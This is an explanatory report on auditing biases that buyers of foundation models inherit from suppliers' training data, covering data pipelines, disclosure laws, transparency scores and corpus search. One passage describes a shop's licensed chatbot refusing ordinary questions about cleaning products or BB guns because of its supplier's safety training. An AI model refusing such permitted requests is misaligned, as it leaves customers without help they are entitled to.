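# Auditing inherited biases in third-party training data of foundation models

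## Who assembles training data and who inherits its biases

A foundation model is a large machine-learning model that one organisation trains on broad data and many others adapt to their own uses. Examples include OpenAI's GPT models, Anthropic's Claude and Meta's Llama. The organisation that trains and offers the model is the supplier, and an organisation that licenses or downloads it is a buyer. Few buyers ever see the corpus, the text the model learned from, but it affects whatever they build on the model. An inherited bias is a systematic skew in a model's behaviour that comes from data or training the buyer did not control.

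A hospital might license a language model to read incoming referral letters and rank them by urgency. Its staff wrote none of the text the model learned from. If that text describes heart attacks mostly as they appear in men, or treatment guidelines mostly as they stood in 2019, the skew may affect which patients are ranked as urgent, although nobody at the hospital introduced it. An audit of inherited bias aims to identify such skews in a model, measure them and, where possible, trace their sources.

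### The supply chain

In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) call an organisation upstream of another if it provides inputs that make the other's AI work possible, and they call the recipient downstream. They extracted relationships among about 9,700 organisations from more than 13,000 public documents. These organisations include chip makers, cloud providers, model developers, application builders, and firms such as Scale AI and Mercor that supply and label data. The map omits private deals, so the hospital could not use it to list everyone who contributed to its model.

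Hospitals can also supply training data. *AI Supply Chains* (Hopkins, Cen and colleagues, 2025) describes an app that summarises doctors' visits. One company trains the app's language model, a second adapts it, and two unrelated hospitals provide the patient data for the adaptation. The developer of a model may not assemble its own training data. *Talkin' 'Bout AI Generation* (Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann, 2023) gives the example of Stable Diffusion, an image generator trained on datasets that LAION, a separate non-profit, had curated.

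The raw material for language models is mostly Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages released in periodic instalments called dumps. Suppliers rarely publish how they process it. The Allen Institute for AI is an exception. Its paper *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) gives the number of web documents at each processing step for the model family of the same name.

| Step | Documents left |
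|---|---|
| Text from 104 Common Crawl dumps | 252.6 billion |
| Filters for spam, adult content, length, repetition and language | 38.8 billion |
| Removal of exact duplicates | 12.8 billion |
| Removal of near-duplicates | 9.8 billion |
| Removal of repeated passages | 9.7 billion |
| Selection by topic and quality score | 3.15 billion |

About one crawled document in eighty contributed to the final training data. Much of the discarded text was spam or duplicates, but several of the steps also affect whose writing survives. The language filter kept only English. *From Data to Device* (2026) reports that, for a small German model, filtering for German cut one dump from 2.3 billion documents to 19.2 million, under 1%, and the other steps reduced it to 1.87 million. A hospital in Hamburg has much less text to draw on than one in Manchester. When removing duplicates, the Olmo developers kept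 the most recently crawled copy from each cluster of near-identical pages, which favours later versions of a page over earlier ones.

The quality score is less neutral than its name suggests. Ettinger and colleagues trained a small classifier to recognise good pages, using chatbot conversations, instructions with answers, and plain-language explanations as positive examples and general web text as negative ones. Prose that resembles a helpful chatbot answer therefore scores well whether or not it is true. In one illustrative setting, the developers discard the lowest-scoring 40% of pages and repeat the top 5% seven times.

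The developers then chose how much of each topic to include. They trained many very small models on different blends of topics, scored those models on benchmark tasks, and used the scores to predict the best blend. The resulting blend gave far more weight to science, technology and software than the web itself does. Using a different set of benchmarks produced a different blend. The final mix holds 5.93 trillion tokens (words or fragments of words), of which web pages supply 76.1%, academic PDFs 13.6%, and Wikipedia with its sister project Wikibooks 0.04%. The web pages run to the end of 2024, but the Wikipedia text stops in March 2023.

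In pretraining, which comes next, the model learns to predict each token in the corpus from the ones before it. This produces a base model, which continues text but does not reliably follow instructions. Olmo 3's developers added a shorter stage on 100 billion tokens rich in mathematics, code and question answering, and another on long documents. Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant. The supplier trains it on example conversations, on pairs of better and worse answers, and by reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that pass a check or that a judge rates highly.

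Buyers also inherit the judgments made in post-training. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) gives the example of a shop whose licensed chatbot refuses ordinary questions about cleaning products or BB guns because the supplier's safety training taught it to avoid those topics. A hospital could have the same problem with letters that describe overdoses. It is often hard to tell from the outside which stage produced a given skew.

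The supplier can sell access to the finished model by keeping it on its own servers and returning answers through an interface, or it can release the weights, the billions of numbers set during training, for buyers to download. The buyer often then fine-tunes the model, which means training it further on a smaller, chosen dataset. Our hospital might use several thousand old referral letters together with the urgency that its staff assigned to each. Those past decisions may also be biased, and the hospital alone would be responsible for those biases.

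Chen, Raj and colleagues (2024), in *On Catastrophic Inheritance of Large Foundation Models*, put the arrangement into a formula. With their symbols spelled out, it reads:

harm = g(buyer's data, f(supplier's data, model, supplier's training method), buyer's training method)

The hospital chooses the first and last arguments of g, but it receives everything inside f ready-made. Chen and colleagues warn that fine-tuning may hide an inherited fault without removing it. Hopkins and colleagues compare the finished model to a blended soup rather than Lego, because nobody can separate out each contributor's ingredients. In a small experiment with bird photographs, they also found that a fairness constraint in the base model changed which trade-offs between accuracy and fairness were available through fine-tuning, even where fine-tuning could undo the constraint. The experiment used a modest image-classification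 network, so it shows that the effect can occur but gives little idea of its size in a language model.

Not every bias in a model comes from its training data. *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* (2026) cites models' preference for machine-written over human-written text, which is unlikely to come from that data.

### Bias relative to a standard

Danks and London (2017) complained in *Algorithmic Bias in Autonomous Systems* that people hamper debate by using "bias" both as a neutral description and as an accusation. They adopted the neutral sense, in which "bias simply refers to deviation from a standard", whether statistical, moral or legal. For an audit, the deviation must also be systematic, so a model that keeps rating letters about women too low is biased, while one that misjudges letters at random is only inaccurate.

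The same behaviour can pass one standard and fail another. Suppose that, among letters that mention chest pain, 20% of those about men and 10% of those about women turn out to concern an emergency. A model that has picked up this difference will rank a man's letter above a woman's letter with identical wording, which does well on accuracy but fails on equal treatment of groups. A doctor might defend the ranking on clinical grounds, but an employer who screened job applications in the same way would be breaking the law in many countries. The 10% may also be wrong, if doctors have tended to miss heart attacks in women. *Measuring Stereotype and Deviation Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) similarly argues that tests that use real-world data as their only reference can amplify the bias already present in society.

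Two further standards apply to what a model writes rather than how it ranks. The first is balance of views, which means that if the hospital asks for a summary of the evidence on a disputed treatment, the summary should represent each serious position fairly. The second is fit to a date, which means that if the hospital asks which guideline applies, the answer should be correct for the date in question, since one that was correct in 2019 may be wrong today. A supplier's statement that its model is "unbiased" therefore means little unless the supplier names the standard.

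A buyer without ground truth can use other models as a reference. *Relative Bias* (2025) calls a model relatively biased when its answers deviate systematically from those of a set of baseline models on the same prompts. This comparison takes little effort and will catch an outlier, but it cannot catch a skew that all the models share, a limitation the paper acknowledges. Models trained on much the same web pages may well share some skews.

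*From Bias to Positionality* (2026) raises a deeper objection, that some questions have no universal standard. Its example is what counts as a real name. Any system that checks names takes a position on this, and calling that position "biased" suggests a neutral alternative that nobody can supply. The objection is strongest when the standard is balance of views, since people who disagree about a treatment usually also disagree about how much space each side deserves. It is much weaker when the standard is fit to a date, because a guideline has a date of issue. The practical answer is to write the standard down, so that a reader who rejects it can discount the result.

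### Ferrara's list of bias types

The survey *Should ChatGPT be Biased?* (Ferrara, 2023) distinguishes six types of bias in language models: demographic, cultural, linguistic, temporal, confirmation, and ideological or political. Temporal bias arises because training data covers limited periods and stops at a cutoff. This distorts what a model reports about current events and can leave it with a poor grasp of historical contexts. Confirmation bias arises because people look for information that agrees with what they already believe, and models trained on the resulting text may produce answers that support particular viewpoints.

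Ferrara defined each bias in two sentences and offered no measurement of either. The account of confirmation bias also joins a claim about how people select and write text to a claim about how a model answers, without evidence that the first causes the second, so it is safer to treat them separately. Confirmation bias in a corpus is an excess of material that supports what its authors already believed, while in a model it is a tendency to support a given view instead of testing it. For example, if a referral letter says that a patient's breathlessness is "probably anxiety", a model with this tendency would summarise the case as anxiety and leave out the swollen leg mentioned in the next paragraph, which could point to a blood clot.

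Later reviewers have not settled on Ferrara's categories. *Bias in Large Language Models* (Guo, Guo and colleagues, 2026) keeps temporal bias, pairing it with geographic skew and tracing it to outdated norms in older text, but omits confirmation bias from its account of bias in training data. It mainly distinguishes intrinsic bias, which is in the model's internal representations whatever the task, from extrinsic bias, which appears when the model performs a particular task. The hospital is concerned with extrinsic bias because it wants to know what happens to its letters.

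### Three levels of access

How much a buyer can find out depends on its access. If the hospital can see only the model's answers, it can test the model by submitting the same letter twice with only the patient's sex changed, or by asking about guidelines from different years. Such tests can show that a skew exists and how large it is on those inputs, but not where it came from, and the results may no longer hold after the supplier updates the model.

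With the model's weights, the hospital can also freeze one version and test it repeatedly, see the probability the model gives to every token, examine its internal representations, and compare its behaviour before and after fine-tuning. If the supplier has released the base model, the hospital can check whether a skew was there before post-training. Suppliers do not always release it, and Ettinger and colleagues note that Alibaba released the weights of Qwen 3 32B but not its base model.

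A model's weights do not contain a readable copy of its training corpus, and the accompanying documents seldom provide the missing information. In *What Carries Forward?*, Islam and Zaman (2026) checked 41 model releases against 24 criteria for disclosure about pretraining. The 27 releases with open weights met 5.19 criteria on average, and none documented the mix of subject areas in its corpus. The 14 more fully open releases averaged 16.07, partly because access to training data was one of the criteria used to define the groups.

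Access to the corpus lets an auditor count how often a group, a claim or a year appears, read the passages and see what the filters removed. Olmo 3 provides this access, as does *Apertus 1.5* (2026), whose developers have made every training dataset available for download. But a skew in the corpus and a matching skew in the model's answers do not prove that one caused the other. Testing this directly requires changing the data and training the model again. Training the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 took about 56 days on 1,024 processors, or roughly $2.75 million at rental prices, so researchers run such tests on much smaller models.

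### Perplexity

Several methods of audit rely on perplexity, a measure of how surprised a model is by a text. The model reads the text one token at a time and, before each token, assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Perplexity uses the probabilities it gave to the tokens that actually came. For n tokens with probabilities p₁ to pₙ,

perplexity = 1 / (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

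Suppose a model is given the word "The" and assigns the next four words, "surgeon said that he", probabilities of 1/8, 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. Their product is 1/256, the fourth root of that is 1/4, and the perplexity is the inverse, 4. This means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely words. If the text instead ends in "she", to which the model assigned only 1/64, the product falls to 1/4,096 and the perplexity rises to 8. Only one word has changed, so the difference reflects how much less likely the model rated a female surgeon.

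*Evaluate Bias without Manual Test Sets* (2025) lists perplexity among the usual indicators of behavioural bias and uses a similar pair of sentences, about a doctor. Calculating perplexity requires the model's probabilities, which anyone with the weights can obtain but which are not always available through an interface. A low value may mean that the exact text was in the model's training data, or only that people often write similar things. Raw perplexities from two models are not directly comparable if the models split text into tokens differently. Ettinger and colleagues avoided this problem by scoring their small trial models in bits per byte, a related measure that divides the total surprise by the length of the text in bytes.

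## What suppliers disclose and what buyers can demand

A buyer that cannot inspect a model's training data depends first on what the supplier publishes about it. Researchers at Stanford, MIT and Princeton have measured such disclosure since 2023 in the Foundation Model Transparency Index. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators worth one point each.

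Each indicator consists of a question, such as which languages make up the training text and in what proportions, and notes on what counts as an answer. Seven companies wrote reports on themselves. For the other six, including Anthropic, Mistral and xAI, the researchers and an AI agent searched public documents. Two researchers scored every answer independently, agreed 89.4% of the time and settled their disagreements by discussion. Companies could then object or disclose more, which raised their scores by almost 10 points on average, so the scores partly reflect how much effort each company put in.

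The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to just over 40 in 2025. IBM scored 95, the highest in the Index's history, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. The fall is hard to interpret because the researchers kept only nine indicators unchanged, made others stricter and scored a different group of companies. Some companies did withdraw information, though. For example, in 2024 AI21 Labs disclosed how much computing power it used for training, but in 2025 it did not.

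Training data is among the weakest areas of disclosure. The researchers asked 12 questions about how a company acquired its data and five about the data's properties: size, languages, subject areas, whether outsiders have access to it, and whether someone else could rebuild it from the description.

| Company | Data acquisition | Data properties |
|---|---|---|
| IBM | 100% | 100% |
| AI21 Labs | 92% | 0% |
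| Writer | 58% | 40% |
| Meta | 33% | 20% |
| Google | 33% | 0% |
| Anthropic | 25% | 0% |
| Alibaba, DeepSeek | 17% | 20% |
| Amazon | 17% | 0% |
| OpenAI | 8% | 0% |
| Midjourney, Mistral, xAI | 0% | 0% |
| Average of all 13 | 31% | 15% |

Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta disclosed only the size of their training data. Without IBM, the average score for data properties would be about 8%. A buyer could learn from AI21 Labs how the company obtained its text, but not how that text divides between languages or subjects. None of the 20 questions about data, as the researchers define them, covers which years the text comes from, so a buyer can learn little about temporal bias even from IBM's perfect score on them.

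No 2026 edition had appeared by early December 2026, and suppliers have since replaced most of the models behind these scores, such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 4. More recent evidence gives little reason to expect better disclosure. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compared sixteen notable open releases with the Open Source Initiative's definition of open source, and none came with the account of training data that the definition requires.

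### Datasheets, model cards and provenance records

Researchers designed formats for this information years before any law required it. In 2018, Gebru and colleagues proposed the datasheet, a list of questions about a dataset's purpose, contents, collection and cleaning that its maker answers. One question is whether the text was collected in the same period it was written, which would not be true of a recent crawl of old news articles.

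The model card, which Mitchell and colleagues proposed in 2019, describes a finished model's intended uses, its test results for different groups and, usually briefly, its training data. A data provenance record traces a dataset back through copies and adaptations to the original sources and their licences. A datasheet would help our hospital most, but the hospital is more likely to get a model card. Wan and colleagues found that companies' model cards and technical reports generally omit even essential facts about the model itself.

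### The EU's public summary of training content

The European Union's AI Act requires suppliers of general-purpose AI models (roughly the Act's term for foundation models) to publish a summary of their training content. The requirement has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and suppliers of older models have until 2 August 2027 to comply. It covers every stage of training and applies to free and open-source models too.

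Suppliers must follow the form in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). One of the notice's stated aims is to help firms that build on a model "to assess the diversity of the data", though much of it concerns copyright.

| Field | What the supplier enters | What an auditor learns |
|---|---|---|
| Latest date | Month and year when the supplier last obtained data | When collection ended, but not how old most of the text is |
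| Size of text data | One of three ranges: under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or more | Almost nothing |
| Languages | A description, with a focus on official EU languages | Which languages are present, but not necessarily their shares |
| Other characteristics | National, regional or demographic features, if readily available | Possibly a skew towards one country or group |
| Large public datasets | Name and link for each dataset above 3% of the public data of its type | Sources that the auditor can download and read |
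| Licensed datasets | Whether there are any, and whether they are text, images or another type | No names, dates or viewpoints |
| Other private datasets | Names if already public, otherwise a general description | Usually only the kind of content |
| The supplier's own web crawl | Start and end months, kinds of site, and the top 10% of domains by amount of content | The main web sources and the period of collection |
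| User data | Which of the supplier's services it came from | That the data exists, but not what people wrote |
| Synthetic data | Models that generated it, by name if they are on the market | Other models whose biases this one may carry |
| Processing | Steps to respect copyright opt-outs and remove illegal content | Nothing about other filtering |

The date fields record when the supplier collected text, which may be long after people wrote it. A crawl from the first half of 2025 can consist mostly of pages from 2015. A single latest date also hides differences between sources. Olmo 3's Wikipedia text stops almost two years before its web pages, but a supplier with the same data would enter only the later date. The supplier would not have to name Wikipedia either, because Wikipedia's share of the data is far below the threshold for a large dataset. An auditor still has to measure the effective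 cutoff from the model's behaviour, because the reported date does not establish it.

The list of domains is the most useful field. A hospital could check it for the publisher of its clinical guidelines, drug regulators and shops that sell supplements. But suppliers do not have to disclose how much text came from each domain, and small firms can list just 5% of domains or 1,000, whichever is lower. The list also covers only pages crawled by the supplier or on its behalf. Common Crawl counts as a public dataset, so a supplier that took all its web text from there could name the dumps, describe in general terms how it selected from them, and list no domains.

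Slant in the training data is the hardest thing to detect from a supplier's summary. It has no field for which positions on a disputed question the corpus contains. The Commission chose not to require suppliers to disclose the exact mix of sources, and it excluded data selection from the section on processing. A supplier that used a quality score like Olmo 3's could describe the score in a single phrase.

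A firm that modifies another company's model, and so becomes the legal provider of the result, reports only the data it added and names the original model. This spares the firm from documenting data it never saw, but buyers then have to look for the rest in earlier providers' summaries. The makers of Bielik, a Polish model built on one from the French company Mistral, used an optional field to describe their Polish and EU legal and administrative text and their Wikipedia pages in Silesian and Kashubian. A buyer needs Mistral's summary to learn about the inherited data. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, looked for that summary in January 2026 and could not find it.

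They found no public summaries from Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI or xAI either. They found four from smaller developers, plus a similar document for Microsoft's Phi-4 that Microsoft had not labelled as a public summary. The summary for Apertus, the open Swiss model, scored highest, with 93% for transparency and 97% for usefulness. Phi-4's document scored 33% and 25%. Microsoft answered a question about whether it had used public data by writing that it follows the relevant laws on personal information.

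These marks measure how well a supplier filled in the form, not how much a reader learns about bias. Bria AI got an A for usefulness, but its model uses only licensed data, about which the form asks very little. The search also took place more than six months before enforcement began, so it shows what suppliers did before anyone could fine them.

### Documentation for firms that build on a model

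The AI Act also gives some buyers a right to private documentation. Under Article 53(1)(b), a supplier must give firms that build its model into their own AI systems enough information to understand the model's capabilities and limitations. Annex XII lists the minimum contents, including the type and provenance of the training data and how it was curated. The public form leaves out most of the curation, so a buyer is more likely to learn about filters and quality scores from the private documentation. But the annex does not specify how detailed this information must be, and it does not mention the data's dates or proportions.

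Suppliers keep the longer list of information in Annex XI ready for regulators. It adds how they selected the data and tried to detect identifiable biases. Buyers have no right to see this information, but they can ask for it in a contract. If the hospital buys a finished triage app instead of building one, the app's maker has the right to documentation. Suppliers of free and open-source models are mostly exempt from the duty to provide it.

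Stricter duties will apply to high-risk systems, which include tools for triaging emergency patients. Article 10 requires their makers to examine training data for biases that could harm people's health or lead to discrimination, and to take measures against them. Most high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses the Act lists and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Until then, the hospital cannot cite Article 10 to a supplier that declines to answer. Even afterwards, it is unclear how a firm could examine training data it cannot obtain.

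### Enforcement by the AI Office

The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, has had enforcement powers since 2 August 2026. It can check whether a supplier has filled in the form correctly and request corrections. Fines run up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents suppliers. Suppliers of models that the Act treats as posing systemic risk received additional questions. Downstream firms can now report problems to the office through a dedicated channel, and the office has opened separate tools for complaints and for whistleblowers.

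Article 89 gives a firm a formal right to complain if its supplier refuses to hand over the Annex XII documentation. A complaint that the model is biased would probably fail under the provisions on summaries and documentation, because they require suppliers to describe their training data but not to balance it.

### California and the US federal government

California's AB 2013 has required developers of generative AI to publish a "high-level summary" of their training datasets since 1 January 2026. As Goodwin's *California’s AB 2013 Takes Effect* (2026) explains, the law applies to systems made publicly available since January 2022 and lists 12 categories of information. The categories that matter most for bias are the datasets' sources or owners, when the developer collected the data and whether collection continues, how the developer cleaned and processed it, and whether the developer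 used synthetic data.

On paper, this covers data processing more directly than the EU form does. But Crowell & Moring's *California’s AB 2013 Requires Generative AI Data Disclosure by January 1, 2026* (2025) points out that legislators did not define "high-level" or provide a compliance mechanism. Orr's *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* (2026) gives OpenAI's disclosure as an example of the result. The disclosure lists publicly available internet sources, licensed datasets, synthetic data, and data from human labellers and users. Most large suppliers could truthfully publish the same list, so it does not help a buyer choose between them.

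xAI sued in December 2025. It argues that publishing such a summary would expose its trade secrets, contrary to the Fifth Amendment, and that the First Amendment bars the state from compelling it to speak. In March 2026, a federal judge refused to block enforcement while the case continues. On 18 November, xAI asked the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, to reverse that refusal. The court had published no decision by 28 November, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, which means developers must still comply.

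An executive order of July 2025 set two "unbiased AI principles", truth-seeking and ideological neutrality, for the language models that federal agencies buy. In memorandum M-26-04 of December 2025, the Office of Management and Budget told agencies to write these principles into contracts and to obtain, at a minimum, an acceptable-use policy, a model, system or data card, guidance for users and a way for users to give feedback. Agencies can accept a model card instead of a data card, so they may learn little about the training corpus. The neutrality principle covers only partisan or ideological judgments that developers encode on purpose. A skew that a model inherited unintentionally would not breach it, although it might breach the truth-seeking principle.

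### What city officials could obtain from vendors

Whatever the law provides, a buyer has to get answers from a vendor. For *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI*, Johnson, Silva and colleagues (2025) interviewed 19 employees of seven US cities for 60 to 90 minutes each between December 2023 and June 2024. They compared the interviews with the cities' procurement handbooks, AI policies and contract templates where they could get them. They found interviewees through professional contacts and those contacts' introductions, which skewed the sample towards large cities.

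Five of the seven cities could not develop AI themselves and had to buy it through their usual purchasing procedures, although some cities had started to add criteria specific to AI. Officials could question vendors, but they knew far less about the products and had little leverage to insist on answers. In some cases nobody questioned the vendor, because employees could acquire free or cheap tools without the usual checks, which apply only above a certain price. Hospital staff bypass such checks in the same way if they paste referral letters into a free chatbot.

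The interviews predate both the EU form and AB 2013, so officials now have more published material to start from. They still need leverage to get anything beyond it. One way to gain leverage is to negotiate together, and during the study local governments formed the Government AI Coalition to increase their influence.

### Suppliers' reasons for secrecy

xAI argues in court that disclosure would reveal trade secrets, and the argument has some force. A mix of topics like Olmo 3's takes many trial runs to find, and a competitor could copy a published mix without doing any. The European Commission accepted a version of this argument when it left the exact mix out of its disclosure form.

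One reply to suppliers that cite trade secrecy is that IBM answered all of the Index's questions about data and still sells its models. Wan and colleagues argue more generally that companies' scores would not range from zero to full marks if secrecy were commercially necessary. This is less persuasive for the largest suppliers, which may have more to lose. IBM estimated the total cost of one of its Granite models at $10 million, a small sum in this industry. A better reply is that suppliers can protect trade secrets by informing buyers in confidence, so secrecy does not justify withholding everything from them.

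Copyright suits give suppliers a different motive for silence, since a list of sources can be used as evidence against them. Anthropic settled one such case for $1.5 billion. This motive doesn't justify silence, because lawmakers wrote the EU disclosure duty partly so that copyright holders could find out whether a supplier had used their work. It also gives buyers a reason to check what suppliers do disclose. In another suit, Meta identified only nine magazine issues from a 17-year period as training data, and the judge found it hard to believe that there were no others, according to Law360's *Meta's 'Fanciful' AI Training Disclosures Leave Judge Doubtful*.

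Suppliers can reasonably cite privacy when they withhold the text itself, since a web crawl contains names, addresses and medical histories, and some suppliers also train on users' conversations. But privacy is a poor reason to withhold totals, such as the number of documents from each year or the share that discuss heart attacks in women, because these figures don't identify anyone.

California's attorney general defends AB 2013 by arguing that disclosure helps consumers choose between models, according to MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026). Orr doubts that even a detailed list of contents can achieve much, because it leaves out why developers chose those contents. For example, suppliers do not explain how their crawlers decide which pages to collect, and research on crawlers suggests that such choices can favour older, well-linked, English-language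 pages from institutions. A preference for older pages would directly affect temporal bias. Figures for the share of text from each year are still worth having, because a buyer could act on them without knowing the crawler's rules.

### Contract terms that would produce evidence

A contract can require a supplier to disclose, in confidence, information that the laws leave out. Some evidence suggests that suppliers respond to business customers. In Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the four companies that sell mainly to businesses scored about five times as many points as the others on questions about data, computing power and other inputs. But this is a small group, and it may differ from the others in other ways. The terms below would give a buyer usable evidence about bias.

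- The supplier states what share of the training tokens comes from each main source, language, subject and year of writing, counted after filtering. For older material, the year of writing may have to be an estimate.
- For each main source, the supplier gives the first and last dates of collection.
- The supplier describes each filter and weighting, states how much text each one removed, and provides a random sample of the discarded documents. This would show a hospital whether a quality filter had thrown out patients' own accounts of their symptoms.
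- The supplier names any model that it started from or used to generate training data, and provides the same information for each or states that it does not have it.
- On request, the supplier searches the corpus for terms or web domains that the buyer chooses and reports the number of matches. The European Commission already recommends a voluntary version of this for copyright holders, who can ask whether a supplier scraped a particular domain.
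- The supplier keeps one version of the model available for an agreed period, gives notice before replacing it, and allows the buyer to test it for bias and publish the results. The right to publish needs to be explicit. Anthropic and OpenAI have sought significant control over what outside evaluators publish, as Stan (2026), in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*, reports.
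- An independent auditor may check a sample of the supplier's answers against the corpus, and the buyer may end the contract if they prove materially wrong.

A single hospital is unlikely to get all of this from a large supplier. It should first ask for a fixed version and permission to test it, because the results of its own tests do not depend on the supplier's records or honesty. A hospital that downloads the weights already has a fixed version but should still check the licence for limits on testing. Dates for each source are a sensible second request, since the supplier can provide them with little work and the hospital would otherwise need many tests to estimate them. Searches and discarded samples take the supplier more work, and a group of hospitals that buys together has a better chance of getting them.

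## Examining a corpus directly and inferring what a hidden one contains

If a supplier has released the corpus, as the developers of Olmo 3 and Apertus have, a buyer can examine it directly instead of relying on the supplier's description. One person reading 250 words a minute without breaks would need more than 30,000 years to finish Olmo 3's final mix. Auditors instead index the corpus to make it searchable, classify a random sample of its documents, and compare the results with another corpus or with the model's answers. When the corpus is closed, they have to infer its contents from the model or from files the supplier publishes with it.

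### Searching an open corpus

An index of a corpus lists the documents that contain each word, much like the index of a book. *What's In My Big Data?* (2023) introduced search and counting tools of this kind for several large corpora, including C4, a collection of about 365 million documents of cleaned web text used to train Google's T5 model. A user could count the documents that mention a phrase or a combination of terms, such as "heart attack" and "women" but not "men". Dodge and colleagues had already audited C4 in 2021 and found a lot of text from unexpected sources, such as patents and US military websites.

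According to *InfiniSearch* (2026), the indexes behind these tools, and a similar one for the 1.6-terabyte corpus of the BLOOM model, have either gone offline or require users to host them. That leaves infini-gram as the only public search service for a pretraining corpus of this size. It keeps a sorted list of every position in the text, so it can find any exact string quickly. *Infini-gram mini* (2025) uses a more compact index to extend exact search to internet-scale text. InfiniSearch, which its developers tested on 22.4 terabytes of text, also retrieves passages worded differently from the query.

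*OLMoTrace* (2025) starts from the model's answer instead of a query. It looks for the longest stretches of the answer that appear word for word in the training data, which is 3.2 billion documents for one Olmo 2 model. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a stretch counts only if it consists of whole words and is not part of a longer match. The user then sees each matching document with 80 tokens of text around the match. If a model told our hospital that women's chest pain is "usually due to anxiety", the hospital could look up pages that contain those words. A match would not prove that the model learned the claim there, because thousands of other pages may make the same claim in different words.

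Search also matches words rather than claims. A page that warns doctors not to mistake women's heart attacks for anxiety uses much the same words as a page that makes the mistake. To tell such pages apart at scale, an auditor needs a classifier, a program that labels each document. Today the classifier is often a language model given a prompt.

### False alarms when a bias is rare

Suppose a corpus has a million documents, and 1,000 of them dismiss heart symptoms in women as anxiety. The hospital's classifier flags 90% of the documents that contain this bias (its recall) and 1% of those that don't (its false-positive rate).

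| | Contain the bias | Do not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 900 | 9,990 | 10,890 |
| Not flagged | 100 | 989,010 | 989,110 |
| Total | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

Only about 8% of the flagged documents contain the bias. If the hospital reported the flagged share as the result, it would put the bias at 1.09% of the corpus, eleven times the true figure. It can correct for this if it knows the classifier's error rates:

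true share = (flagged share − false-positive rate) / (recall − false-positive rate)

Here that gives (1.089% − 1%) / (90% − 1%) = 0.1%, which is right. But the estimate is very sensitive to small errors in the false-positive rate. If the hospital had put that rate at 0.9% instead of 1%, the estimate would more than double, and at 1.1% it would be negative. To measure a false-positive rate of 1% to within a tenth of a percentage point, the hospital would have to run the classifier on nearly 40,000 documents that people had already confirmed to be free of the bias.

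Checking the flagged documents again takes less work. A second classifier with the same error rates, and mistakes unrelated to the first's, would keep 810 of the 900 true cases and about 100 of the false ones, so 89% of the remaining documents would be correctly flagged. In practice, two language models trained on similar text will share many mistakes, so the gain will be smaller. Staff should therefore also read a few hundred of the flagged documents, chosen at random. Neither check recovers the 100 true cases that the first classifier missed.

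### Political content in three families of models

The most thorough recent study of slant in open corpora is *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025), in which Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues set out to measure political leaning across whole corpora. Earlier researchers had searched for narrower subjects, such as 32 US Supreme Court cases. The current version of the 2025 study covers Olmo 3, Falcon2 and Pythia, which the team chose because their training datasets overlap as little as possible.

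They randomly sampled 500,000 documents from Olmo 3's main pretraining corpus and 200,000 from most of the other datasets. They left out code and mathematics and discarded non-English text. Two language models, Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma4-31B, then labelled each document left, right or neutral, using a prompt about partisan vocabulary, policy positions and one-sided coverage. If only one model labelled a document left or right, that label was used. If one model labelled it left and the other right, Gemma's label was used.

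| Dataset | Use | Left | Right | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 | Olmo 3, pretraining | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 |
| Dolmino 3 | Olmo 3, later pretraining | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 |
| RefinedWeb | Falcon2, pretraining | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 |
| The Pile | Pythia, pretraining | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 |
| Example conversations | Olmo 3, post-training | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.28 |
| Better and worse answers | Olmo 3, post-training | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.46 |

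Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in all six datasets. Post-training data contained less political text than pretraining data, but that text was more lopsided. Ceron and colleagues do not argue that the two sides should be equally represented. The labels follow US party lines, so a buyer outside the US might want a different standard.

The classifier's labels are imperfect. On 2,923 news articles that people had rated, it found 59% of the left-leaning articles and 75% of the right-leaning ones, which suggests that the study may understate the skew to the left. False positives are a bigger worry, because most documents are neutral. The classifier gave a political label to 14% of the neutral news articles. Its false positive rate on ordinary web pages must be much lower, since only 6% of the Dolma 3 sample got a political label, but even a 2% rate would make about a third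 of those labels wrong. A second test, on documents from a Dolma corpus, included no neutral documents, so it can't measure the false positive rate.

Ceron and colleagues also checked their result by counting documents from news outlets with a known leaning. Left-leaning outlets supplied 1.09% of Dolma 3 and right-leaning outlets 0.20%. This agrees with the main result but adds little to it. The check still depended on the classifier, although they describe it as classifier-free, because they counted only documents it had already labelled left or right. Left-leaning outlets also made up 79% of their list (74 of 94), close to their 85% share of the matched documents in Dolma 3.

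### The correlation with the models' answers

To compare the data with the models, Ceron and colleagues then took 239 policy statements, such as a proposal for free childcare three days a week, from voting-advice websites in seven European countries. They gave each model 72 versions of each statement and sampled 30 answers to each version. They used the answers to score each model from −1 (consistent opposition) to 1 (consistent support) on eight issues, including migration, welfare and the environment.

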